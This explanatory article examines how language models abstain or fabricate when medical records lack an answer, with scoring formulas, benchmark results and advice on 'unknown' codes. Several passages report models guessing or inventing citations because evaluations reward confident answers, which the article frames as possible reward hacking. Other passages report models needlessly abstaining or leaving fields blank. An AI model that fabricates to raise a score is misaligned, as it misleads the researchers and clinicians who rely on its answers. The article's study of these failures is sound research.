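This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only when

p > c / (1 + c).

The table applies the rule to the 400 silent letters, where "no" is right for 90% of the patients.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Confidence above which answering pays | Average score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.0 |

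(The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the later journal version.)

When c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. The advantage of guessing is clearest on multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on such a test beats abstaining even if the model knows nothing about the subject. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip earns half a point on average.

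The last column shows that this remedy is hard to apply to medical records. Even a penalty of 3 would not discourage the unsupported "no", because the guess is right so often that the penalty would have to be above 9. But the table assumes that the scorer checks answers against the patient's true condition. If the scorer checks them against the letter instead, "not documented" earns the full point and "no" is wrong. A hospital that tests models on its own records should therefore check answers against the letter, which removes the reward for guessing without any penalty.

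By then, though, the developer has already trained the model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

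| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is the better model on accuracy alone, but with a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini loses about 5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini loses about 56.

The same comparison shows that the prompt has a large effect on whether a model answers. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that only right answers would count and that it should make its best guess, it left just 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%. Requiring a value in every field of a questionnaire amounts to much the same instruction.

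Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can therefore get a higher rating for a plausible made-up answer than for admitting that it doesn't know.

### Is the reward really the cause?

The formula shows what a model should do if its only aim is a high score, but it does not show that training produces such a model. Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The incentive to guess can be overcome, at least partly, since GPT-5-mini left most of the SimpleQA questions unanswered even though the popular tests give no credit for doing so.

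Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the cause more directly by putting 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some obscure ones and some none at all. Made-up citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with later training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in models that had gone through later training, but not in pretrained ones. These results fit the incentive account. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be greatest where invention was most tempting, and it wasn't. Another possible explanation is that the models had simply learned to follow instructions, which might lead them to supply citations on request whether or not any existed. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes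 the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of that type, though on different tasks. A moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but weaker evidence that existing models guess because of the rewards they received, since changing the rewards could reduce guessing even if something else caused it.

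Overconfidence also matters, because a model that overestimates its chance of being right will keep guessing even under a sensible scoring rule. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how errors and abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

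Other critics accept this explanation but doubt that companies will act on it. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that measuring uncertainty could greatly raise costs, and that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This objection is weaker for medical questionnaires, because a researcher building a dataset has good reason to prefer a missing answer to a made-up one and can choose a model accordingly.

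### Questions that assume something false

"When was her diabetes diagnosed?" is a worse question to ask about the letter than "Does she have diabetes?" because it assumes that she has the disease. Answering with any date would imply both that she has diabetes and that it was diagnosed then, and the letter supports neither claim. If the field accepts only dates, the model can't reject the assumption.

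Omar and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical prompts to see whether models would question them or elaborate on them. A review by Adiniaev and colleagues reports that models gave detailed responses to the fabricated input in up to 82% of cases, which is the highest rate, not the average. The test differs from a questionnaire because the false detail was in the description of the patient, which a model has some reason to trust, whereas the diabetes question puts it in the researcher's own words and gives the model a letter to check it against. The 82% therefore shows how readily models can build on a false premise, but it does not estimate how often they would invent a date of diagnosis. It is perhaps more relevant to records that contain a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis copied forward from an old note.

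Surveys usually solve this with a filter question. Here, the questionnaire would first ask whether the letter documents diabetes, and ask for the date only after a "yes". This order seems to help models too, since the two models that Ahsan and colleagues tested gave far fewer wrong answers when the request for evidence came in a second prompt.

People also answer questions about things that don't exist. In a study Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, interviewers asked Americans about repealing the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

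The closest equivalent for models is *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests them with questions about concepts that don't exist. The models behaved much as they did with real but rare concepts, and earlier research had found that models make up more about a concept the less often it appears in their training data. An unfamiliar name in a question, such as a rare syndrome's, may therefore lead a model to make up an answer whether or not the syndrome is real.

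The comparison between people and models has limits. Someone who opposes the "Public Affairs Act" may be expressing a general distrust of government, so the answer still reveals something about that person, whereas a made-up date of diagnosis reveals nothing about the patient. People may also answer because they are embarrassed to admit that they haven't heard of a law, and there is no reason to think embarrassment affects a model's answer. Finally, the survey respondents had nothing to consult, but the model is given the letter, so a made-up answer is also a failure to use the evidence.

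### A gap in the record or a gap in knowledge

All these causes make a model answer when it should abstain, but it can lack an answer either because it lacks medical knowledge or because the record lacks the information. Suppose another letter gives the woman's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as 62 mmol/mol. To interpret this result, a model needs the usual threshold for diabetes, which is 48. The original letter contains no such result, so more medical knowledge wouldn't help a model determine whether she has diabetes.

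Better knowledge may even make the second problem harder to detect. If a model has learned exactly how common diabetes is among 61-year-old women with high blood pressure, it can make a better guess. That guess is more likely to pass a check against the patient's true condition, even though it has no more support in the letter than a bad guess would.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can distinguish the two kinds of gap. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. Some were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, while others had a definite answer that a model might not be able to find. A model could answer, say that the question was faulty, or say that the question was beyond its ability. Each model received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for recognising each kind of gap. On questions that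 depended on knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising faulty questions but only 29.0 for recognising its own limits.

Extra reasoning often made this worse. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits, while the version that reasons at length scored 0.0, although the two solved about the same share of the problems. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning leads a model to treat every problem as solvable, so when it fails to solve one, it tends to respond that the question is flawed.

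These were general questions without a medical record attached, so the scores may not apply to chart abstraction. If the same confusion occurs there, some "not documented" answers will be wrong. For example, a model that failed to interpret the HbA1c result might report that the letter doesn't answer the question, and the researcher would then wrongly record the information as missing. Checking a sample of these answers with a stronger model would reveal some of these errors.

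If the letter doesn't show whether the woman has diabetes, the answer has to come from outside the model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, makes the general point that some questions have no available answer, however large the model is or however well it can search and reason, and that a model can abstain from them. Searching helps only if the fact is written down somewhere. The woman's other letters or laboratory results may settle the question, and if they don't, someone has to ask her or test her blood.

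## Does the model use an "unknown" option when it is offered one?

When a record doesn't contain the answer to a question, an "unknown" option gives the model a correct answer, but the model still has to choose it. Survey researchers found the same problem with people. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave random halves of American national samples two versions of a question, only one of which explicitly offered "don't know" or "no opinion". Offering the option typically moved about a fifth of respondents out of the substantive answers, while the balance of opinion among the rest usually changed little. It seems that many people with no opinion will give one unless the interviewer makes clear that they don't have to.

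Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, replied that the option also lets people avoid effort. In nine experiments across three household surveys, the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and people chose it more readily when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud. Leaving the option out did not lower the quality of the answers, so offering it mainly kept researchers from recording some opinions that people really held. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, describe this as the conventional wisdom since then and argue for reassessing it.

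The objection applies only partly to medical records. It assumes that a respondent who tried harder would find an answer, but more effort won't find diabetes in a letter that never mentions it. The objection is therefore no reason to leave the option out when the records may not contain the answer. It applies better to a long record that contains the answer but requires the model to reconcile several documents to find it. The model could then choose "not documented" instead of doing that work.

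### Measuring abstention

Unknown recall is the share of unanswerable questions to which the model answers "unknown". A model can score 100% by answering "unknown" to every question, so two other measures are also needed. The precision of "unknown" answers is the share of those answers that are correct. Needless abstention is the share of answerable questions to which the model answers "unknown".

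Suppose a researcher has 1,000 clinic letters, of which 400 do not mention diabetes and 600 settle whether the patient has it.

| Model's answer | Letter is silent | Letter settles it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not documented" | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| "Yes" or "no" | 100 | 570 | 670 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Unknown recall is 300/400 (75%), the precision of "not documented" is 300/330 (91%), and needless abstention is 30/600 (5%).

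Few studies of real records publish all three measures, but they can be roughly calculated from the Tübingen results. Llama-3.1-8B's unknown recall was about 62%, meaning it agreed with the staff in 4.8 of every 7.8 cases where they had entered "unknown". About 71% of its "unknown" answers matched the form, and it wrongly answered "unknown" for just over 2% of the fields that had a value. These figures are rough because they come from only ten patients. They may also understate the model's recall, because the staff may have entered "unknown" for some facts that were in the notes.

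GPT-4's specificity, 87.5% for one cognitive test and 66% for the other, is also a kind of unknown recall. So a small model and an old one both reported more than half of the gaps in the records. Most other evaluations have given much lower figures.

### A cardiac registry

In August 2026, *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* tested abstention on raw hospital records. The questions came from an American registry of heart catheterizations and procedures to open blocked arteries, to which more than 1,600 hospitals contribute. Two certified abstractors independently answered whichever of 232 questions applied to each of 25 patients, before seeing any of the model's answers. They agreed on about 98% of the 4,214 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

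Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the easier ones. The prompt contained the registry's definition and value set for each question, along with an instruction to answer when confident and decline otherwise. For each question, the model received only the kinds of document that abstractors had judged relevant.

The models declined to answer in 43 of 4,214 cases (1%). Their answers matched the abstractors' exactly in 87% of cases, matched in part in 2%, and were wrong in 9%, or nearly 400. Even if all 43 would otherwise have been mistakes, declining prevented only about one mistake in ten.

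Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required. Accuracy fell steadily from the first category to the last. The table covers the 157 questions that applied to at least 20 patients.

| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medication given or event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Condition present or absent | 41 | 94.9% |
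| Administrative detail | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or other measurement | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of an event | 4 | 62.0% |

The models declined more often on harder questions, from 0.2% of the time for medications and events to 4.9% for timing. But this increase was much smaller than the rise in errors, and the models often declined the wrong questions. The precision and recall published for each question let us calculate how often the models declined it. When asked why the patient had come to the catheterization laboratory, the model was right for three patients and wrong for 22. For the time of arrival, it was right for five and wrong for 20. It never declined either question. Across the 18 questions with accuracy below 80%, the models gave 157 wrong answers and declined 11 times.

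Six of those 11 concerned one question, about plans for bypass surgery after discharge. The model answered that question for the other 18 patients and was right about 17 of them. Abstention should leave few errors among the remaining answers, as it did here. But the abstractors had found an answer for all 24 patients, so the model may have abstained in some cases that it could have got right.

The study has no figure for unknown recall because its scoring never counted declining as the right answer. It shows whether the models declined when they would otherwise have answered wrongly, not whether they noticed that a record lacked the answer. A model that misreads a triage note has found an answer in the record, and nothing in the text indicates that it should decline.

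The abstractors agreed with each other 98% of the time, so it is unlikely that the hardest questions generally lack a single right answer and that the models' errors on them are defensible. Even if all of the abstractors' 80 or so disagreements had been on the 26 questions about interpretation and timing, they would have disagreed on about 13% of those answers, while the models failed to match them on about a quarter. An individual question, such as the time of arrival, could still have more than one defensible answer, because nobody recorded how often the abstractors agreed on each question.

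Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it. The company's own abstractors also produced the reference standard. Because the company employs trained abstractors, it has an interest in finding that they far outperform a language model, so an independent replication would be welcome. The model's low rate of declining to answer is harder to attribute to this interest, since it is a simple count that doesn't depend on the reference standard. However, the rate does depend on the prompt, and the study tried only one instruction about when to decline.

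The pilot, on three patients at another hospital, contains a hint about that instruction. The same models that almost never declined to answer often reported that a document was insufficient when the prompt asked about exactly that. The model had to list every document that might bear on a question and state whether it could answer from each one. For questions about medical history, it listed 89 documents on average and judged 42% of them usable. For questions about the episode of care, it judged 40% usable. However, a single document is more likely to lack the answer than a whole record, and nobody checked these judgements against the documents.

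### Examination questions and published cases

Most tests of abstention use examination questions instead of records. They are easy to make by deleting the right answer from a list of options, but they test medical knowledge rather than how accurately a model reads a particular record, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would choose "not documented" in chart abstraction. They are more useful for comparing models, wordings and instructions.

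MetaMedQA is a set of 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Each has six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "I don't know" is the correct answer to 162 questions, 100 of which concern an organ that doesn't exist. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested two new models on the set (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for 8.6% of the 162 questions, and for 4.3% when it answered without reasoning first. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that assigns probabilities to the listed options instead of writing text, chose it for 10.5%.

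Jev answered "I don't know" only 18 times, and 17 of those answers were correct. It therefore abstained needlessly on one question in 1,211, or less than 0.1%. A human abstractor with that record would be answering far too freely, and could say "not documented" much more often before the caution did any harm.

The strict scoring makes both models look somewhat worse than they were. Of the 100 questions about the imaginary organ, Jev answered 38 with "None of the above", which counts as a failure even though it makes no false claim. It gave substantive answers to another 52. The instruction also pushed the models towards answering, since it asked which option was correct and did not mention that a question might have no correct answer.

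Warning a model that some questions are unanswerable can make it choose "unknown" much more often. Griot and colleagues, who built the test, had earlier found that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that the figure rose to between 44.4% and 51.8% with prompts that included a warning. This is the best direct evidence that a warning works, because the model and the questions stayed the same. GPT-6 Sol and Jev received no warning, so their low scores do not show that newer models ignore warnings.

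### The wording of the option

How often a model chooses the option also depends on the option's name. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of examination questions and on cases published in a medical journal. It replaced the correct answer with one of three options: "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Choosing any of the three avoids a wrong answer. On the published cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" a quarter of the time and "I need assistance" a fifth of the time. Most of the other models showed the same order of preference.

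Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every listed answer, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide. Averaged across the models, they chose "I don't know" only 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the set of questions, and a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in the study when the right answer was present, chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

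Adding "I don't know" did not reliably reduce the wrong answers either. Only four of the 17 models moved towards the new option as expected, and some of the others, including GPT-5.2, gave more wrong answers after it was added. On the published cases, GPT-5.2 did 3 percentage points worse without written reasoning and 6 points better with it. On one of the examination sets, it did better without written reasoning and worse with it. These shifts are small, they come from 400 questions per set, and the models' settings allowed some randomness. They are weak evidence that an unknown option does harm, and stronger evidence that one cannot rely on it to help without testing it.

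The wording of an "unknown" option can also be false. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to 500 examination questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, GPT-5 for 19% and Llama-3-8B for 16%. But a question about which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy still gives enough information to determine the answer after vitamin C is removed from the options. A model therefore has a reason to reject "insufficient information", although it is wrong to choose another vitamin instead. Part of the apparent overconfidence in this test may come from the option's inaccurate wording.

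GPT-5 chose the "unknown" option half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80% on only 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would seem more cautious if abstentions were the only measure.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues added cautionary notes to prompts that offered only the four ordinary answers, always including the right one, so the model had no way to act on the notes. The strongest note said that the information might be insufficient and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Accuracy barely changed. The researchers also conclude that cautionary wording does not make models abstain, but their experiment cannot support this, and it does not contradict the large effect of warnings on GPT-4o.

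### Missing information

In July 2026, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested models on two altered versions of 100 exam questions. One version removed the description of the patient, kept the question and its options, and added an option stating that there was not enough information. The other replaced the right answer with a statement that none of the other options was correct. The first version is closer to a medical record that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt told the models that one option might indicate that information was missing or that no other option was correct, and that they should select it if it fitted best.

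With that explanation, the four models abstained far more often than in the other tests. When the case was missing, Grok 4.3 picked a substantive answer for 10% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15%, GPT-5.5 for 17% and Claude Opus 4.8 for 20%. When the answer was missing, the rates ranged from 6% to 18%. A run with 300 questions gave similar results.

The same method failed on a second set of examination questions, where the models gave a substantive answer 86% to 92% of the time after the case was deleted. Those questions were short, and the remaining sentence was often enough to answer them. Deleting text from a medical record can also leave a question answerable, because a fact missing from the diagnosis section may still appear in the list of drugs.

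Watanabe and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating whether the information was sufficient in 1,080 pairs of cases from 15 clinical scoring systems. The five models had to pick one case from each pair, so their general willingness to answer could not affect the score. On the basic pairs, the models chose wrongly 34% to 43% of the time when they answered at once, which is not much better than guessing. When they reasoned first, they were wrong 2% to 20% of the time.

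GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, so at least one recent model can tell very well whether information is sufficient when asked directly. When models rarely abstain in other tests, the reason may therefore be their readiness to answer more than their ability to notice missing information. However, the two kinds of test used different tasks, and the paired cases averaged only 41 tokens, while a hospital record may run to hundreds of documents. The models also tended to mistake more relevant facts for enough facts, which is more likely to matter in a long record because it nearly always contains something relevant.

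Reasoning helps less consistently when a model has to say, without being prompted, that it can't answer. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered "unknown" to only 14 of the 162 questions where that was the right answer, up from seven without it. Ren and colleagues found that reasoning could destroy a model's ability to recognize its own limits on mathematical problems.

### Who decides whether a model abstained

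A program can count the unknown answers in a questionnaire with a value set, but free text needs a judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. In a second experiment, Afrasyab removed the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether each model's reply acknowledged that something was missing. Four language models, including GPT-5.5, judged the replies. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it rated 14% of them unjustifiably definite, which made it the second most cautious of the four. When the three models from other companies judged them, the figure was 30%, and GPT-5.5 dropped to third.

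The four models acting as judges were also more lenient than one of the two independent doctors who read a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. That doctor found 52% of the replies suitably cautious and the other found 70%, while the judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. Because the sample was small and the doctors disagreed on a quarter of it, it isn't clear exactly how lenient the judges were. The test was also partly faulty, since 14 of the 33 different messages in the sample could still be answered after the cut.

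A coded "unknown" option can be useful even if a model underuses it. If a model answers in free text, such as "no clear evidence of diabetes, though her blood pressure is raised", somebody has to decide whether that means "no" or "unknown". If the model has to return a code, the answer is already classified, and the researcher can compare the code with the letter.

### A prompt that changed several things at once

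One study of note-writing seems to show that telling a model to output "unknown" reduces made-up content. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, and tried 18 versions of the process. Doctors checked each sentence. Between the third and eighth versions, major hallucinations fell from four to one, major omissions from 24 to ten and minor omissions from 114 to 74. Asgari and colleagues credit structured prompting, new style rules and the instruction to output "unknown" where the transcript lacked information.

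Little of this can be attributed to "unknown". The third version of the prompt already instructed GPT-4 to return "[NOT MENTIONED]" when the transcript contained nothing on a point, so the model could abstain in both versions. The eighth version added "unknown" only as a possible status for each problem on the patient's problem list. It also used a different template for the whole note and a longer set of style rules. One rule required the model to include every important negative finding, which alone could explain much of the fall in omissions. Another required it always to document whether the patient had drug allergies, which may make it less likely to abstain when the consultation didn't cover them.

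The fall in major hallucinations is also too small to be strong evidence. If five errors were divided at random between two equally good versions, a split of four to one or more uneven would occur three times in eight. A later version introduced "unknown" again but also had the model revise its own note in a second pass, so it does not isolate the effect either. A proper test would run the same prompt with and without the word "unknown" on the same transcripts, and on many more than 25 of them.

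### What offering, explaining and warning achieve

Listing an "unknown" option has little effect by itself on examination questions. GPT-6 Sol, Jev and GPT-4o each chose it for about a tenth of the unanswerable questions or fewer. The option is still necessary, because without it a model that follows the value set cannot abstain.

Prompts that explain when to use the "unknown" option have produced very different results, perhaps because they tie the choice to different things. The cardiac prompt tied it to the model's confidence, and the models declined 1% of the time. The Tübingen prompt tied it to whether the model could find the information in the notes, and a much smaller model recognized about 62% of the unknowns. Other results fit this explanation. Models prefer "None of the Above", which is a claim about the options, to "I don't know", which is a claim about the model. In the work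 of Ren and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was much better at recognizing faulty questions than at recognizing its own limits. If this pattern holds for records, "not documented" should work better than "unsure", and "choose this if no sentence in the record settles the question" should work better than "choose this if you are not confident". This is only a reasonable guess, because no study has compared such instructions on the same records. Wording the option this way would also not help with the time of arrival, where the record contains several answers and the model picks the wrong one.

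Warning the model that some questions have no answer is the best-supported way to get it to use the "unknown" option. The warning raised GPT-4o's unknown recall (the share of unanswerable questions it marked "unknown") by 40 percentage points or more, though GPT-4o still answered about half of these questions. Afrasyab found high rates of abstention with a similar hint, which is consistent with this result, but that study had no unwarned group for comparison.

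Little is known about how often a warning makes a model abstain when it should answer. The tests by Afrasyab, by Guo and colleagues and by Tahermazandarani and colleagues offered an abstention option only where that option, or another abstention option beside it, was correct, so a model that always abstained would have looked perfect. Studies of medical records give reason for concern, because MedGemma left three fields entirely empty in the bowel disease study and the stronger models in the North Carolina study also tended to return blanks. Models that already tend to leave fields blank may not need a warning.

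How much needless abstention a researcher can accept depends on how often the records are silent. Let s be the share of questions that the records don't answer, R the rise in unknown recall that a warning brings, and A the rise in needless abstention. Among N questions, the warning removes N × s × R fabricated answers and loses N × (1 − s) × A answers that the records did support. The two are equal when

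A = R × s / (1 − s).

For a rise of 40 percentage points in unknown recall, the limits are as follows.

| Share of questions that the records don't answer | Rise in needless abstention at which losses equal gains |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 points |

If a fabricated answer does three times as much damage as a missing one, each limit is three times as high. Some of the lost answers would have been wrong anyway, which raises the limits further. A warning is therefore clearly worth adding to a questionnaire about symptoms that doctors mention only occasionally. For a registry whose abstractors find nearly every item, a warning could remove more correct answers than wrong ones, so the researcher should first count how often the model abstains needlessly on records whose answers are already known.

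## What does "unknown" mean, and how should it be analysed?

Even when a model uses the unknown option correctly, many cells in the researcher's data will contain "not documented". That answer can cover several situations that need different handling. The table shows how each could arise from the invented letter, with a nurse's note added to create a contradiction.

| Situation | Question and evidence | What could settle it |
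|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Does she have diabetes? The letter contains nothing about it. | Another document, or asking her |
| Mentioned but inconclusive | Does she have chronic high blood pressure? There is one raised reading, and some unnamed tablets. | Earlier readings, or the name of the tablets |
| Contradictory | Does she smoke now? The doctor wrote that she no longer smokes, and a nurse wrote on the same day that she smokes five a day. | A rule about which document takes priority, or asking her |
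| Not applicable | How many cigarettes a day does she smoke now? She has given up. | Nothing, because there is no value to find |
| Missed by the model | Has she ever smoked? The letter implies that she has, but the model returns "not documented". | A second reading of the letter |

Answers to follow-up questions are easy to misclassify. If a model answers "not applicable" when asked which insulin a patient takes, it has in effect recorded that the patient does not have diabetes.

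Chart reviewers have long used more than one code for missing answers. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* describes a 2008 collection of 1,237 discharge summaries in which experts classified diseases as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. The abstractors in *Coding of Childhood Psychiatric and Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Electronic Health Records* had two codes for "unable to ascertain", one for notes they were blocked from seeing and one for notes with too little information. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, lists 15 reasons for a missing value in *ValueSet data-absent-reason*, including "not asked", "asked but declined" and "not performed".

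A model reading a letter cannot use all of these codes. If the letter doesn't mention diabetes, nobody can tell whether the doctor didn't ask or asked and didn't write down the answer. HL7's list also has no code for a record that contradicts itself, though this is common. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), professional abstractors working with a language model described conflicting answers extracted from a single note. They regarded such uncertainty as largely inevitable, but had no way to record it or to ask the model to report it. A questionnaire could reasonably offer "not mentioned", "unclear", "conflicting" and "not applicable", since a careful reader can tell these apart from the text alone.

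More codes help only if the model applies them consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, read 6,500 discharge summaries with three differently worded prompts. Each prompt contained the same 17 items, such as kidney injury and financial hardship, with the answer options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Of the 24,523 disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". One prompt also seemed to make the model treat a missing cognitive assessment as evidence that the patient's mental state was normal.

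These figures show that a count of explicit denials could depend heavily on the prompt. They don't show which prompt was right, because Murin did not check the answers against the notes. Murin suggests merging "no" and "not documented" where the analysis needs only the "yes" answers, or asking about documentation in a separate field. For the letter, one field would record whether it mentions diabetes, and another whether she has it.

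### When silence can mean "no"

Clinicians leave many normal findings out of the record, so a researcher who always codes an unmentioned finding as "unknown" will lose information. American cancer registries have explicit rules for when to code an unmentioned finding as "no", and these rules vary by question.

*Coding EOD Regional Nodes*, from the US government's cancer statistics programme, SEER, says a registrar may record nearby lymph nodes as free of cancer if nobody mentions their involvement, the disease is localized and the patient received standard treatment. If the tumour is no longer localized and there is no information about the nodes, the code is "unknown". An archived training page, *Coding "None" vs. "Unknown" in the Collaborative Staging System*, gives the reasoning behind an earlier version of the rule. Clinicians typically report positive findings and leave out negative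 ones, and insurers often refuse to pay for scans that doctors expect to be normal. The treatment is also evidence, because distant spread would have changed it. For organs that a doctor can see or feel, such as the breast, the page says there should still be some description of the nodes.

The registries' rule for smoking is the opposite. NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, which registries across North America use, classifies a patient as "unknown if ever smoked" if their record has nothing about smoking. The same code applies if the record contains only "No" for tobacco use, presumably because a former smoker could also give that answer.

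We can explain the difference by how much more often clinicians record a finding when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have some finding.

| Recorded if present | Recorded if absent | Silent records | Silent records of patients who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 725 | 5 (0.7%) |
| 60% | 60% | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| 40% | 60% | 420 | 60 (14%) |

The top row might describe coughing up blood, which a chest doctor would almost always write down. Reading silence as "no" would then be wrong for only five patients. In the middle row, silence carries no information, because the finding is as common among the silent records as among all patients. In the bottom row, the finding is more common among the silent records, which could happen with something that patients or doctors avoid discussing. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based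 research* warns against treating silence about homelessness as "no", since some clinicians are uncomfortable asking about it and others don't think it worth noting.

A record that doesn't mention a condition is also little evidence of its absence if nobody checked for it. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (Williams, 2021) uses the term "hidden missingness" for conditions that a dataset labels absent although no clinician investigated them. A "no" based on little information is a "weak no", as opposed to a "strong no" based on good information. SEER's condition about standard treatment helps to exclude weak noes, because a doctor normally considers how far a cancer has spread before choosing the treatment.

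Studies differ in how they treat missing information. The chart reviewers in *Quality of care in elder emergency department patients with pneumonia* assumed that missing categories meant "not present, negative, or not performed", depending on the variable. *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence*, a tutorial, allows researchers to treat the absence of any record of a diagnosis as "no", but tells them to mark baseline variables extracted from text as missing when the extraction finds nothing. Both rules could apply to a diabetes column that a model extracts from letters. The choice should probably depend on how much text there is. Ten years of letters, prescriptions and blood tests with no sign of diabetes are fair evidence that a patient doesn't have it, but the invented letter provides hardly any.

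### Smoking status in 1,000 records

Suppose a model finds the smoking status of 600 out of 1,000 patients, and 150 of the 600 smoke. Smoking status is missing from the other 400 records. The estimated smoking rate then depends on what the researcher assumes about those 400 patients.

| Treatment of the silent records | Assumed share of smokers among them | Smoking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read silence as "no" | 0% | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |
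| Drop the silent records | 25% | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Count them all as smokers | 100% | 550 / 1,000 = 55% |

If x is the share of smokers among the 400, the rate for all 1,000 patients is

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × x = 15% + 0.4x.

Dropping the silent records assumes that x is 25%, the same as in the other records. We can't check this from the 600 answers, so without further assumptions the data are consistent with any rate from 15% to 55%. Even this range assumes that all 600 answers are correct.

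The range of possible rates is always as wide as the share of records that don't give an answer. The ASCO Post's *Smoking Status of the US Cancer Population* reports that a national cancer database contained the smoking status of over 96% of patients diagnosed in 2023, so the missing answers could change the smoking rate by less than four percentage points. *Mining Severe Drug Hypersensitivity Reaction Cases in Pediatric Electronic Health Records* describes a well-known set of 490 discharge summaries in which smoking status was unknown in 315, or 64%, which is too much missing information for any statistical method to make up for.

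A small amount of new information helps far more. If the researcher telephones 50 of the 400 patients, chosen at random, and five of them smoke, the estimates are 10% for x and 19% for the overall rate. Allowing for chance in the sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is roughly 17% to 24%, provided that all 50 answer truthfully.

In *Smoker, ex-smoker or non-smoker?*, Marston, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied 354,204 patients who had recently joined a British general practice. Practices had recorded a smoking status for 84% of them within a year, and 28% of those patients smoked. The researchers then used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values that are plausible given the patient's other data. The estimated smoking rate was 25% when patients without a recorded status could have any status, and 20% when the researchers assumed that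 practices had recorded every smoker. The rate in a national survey was 21%.

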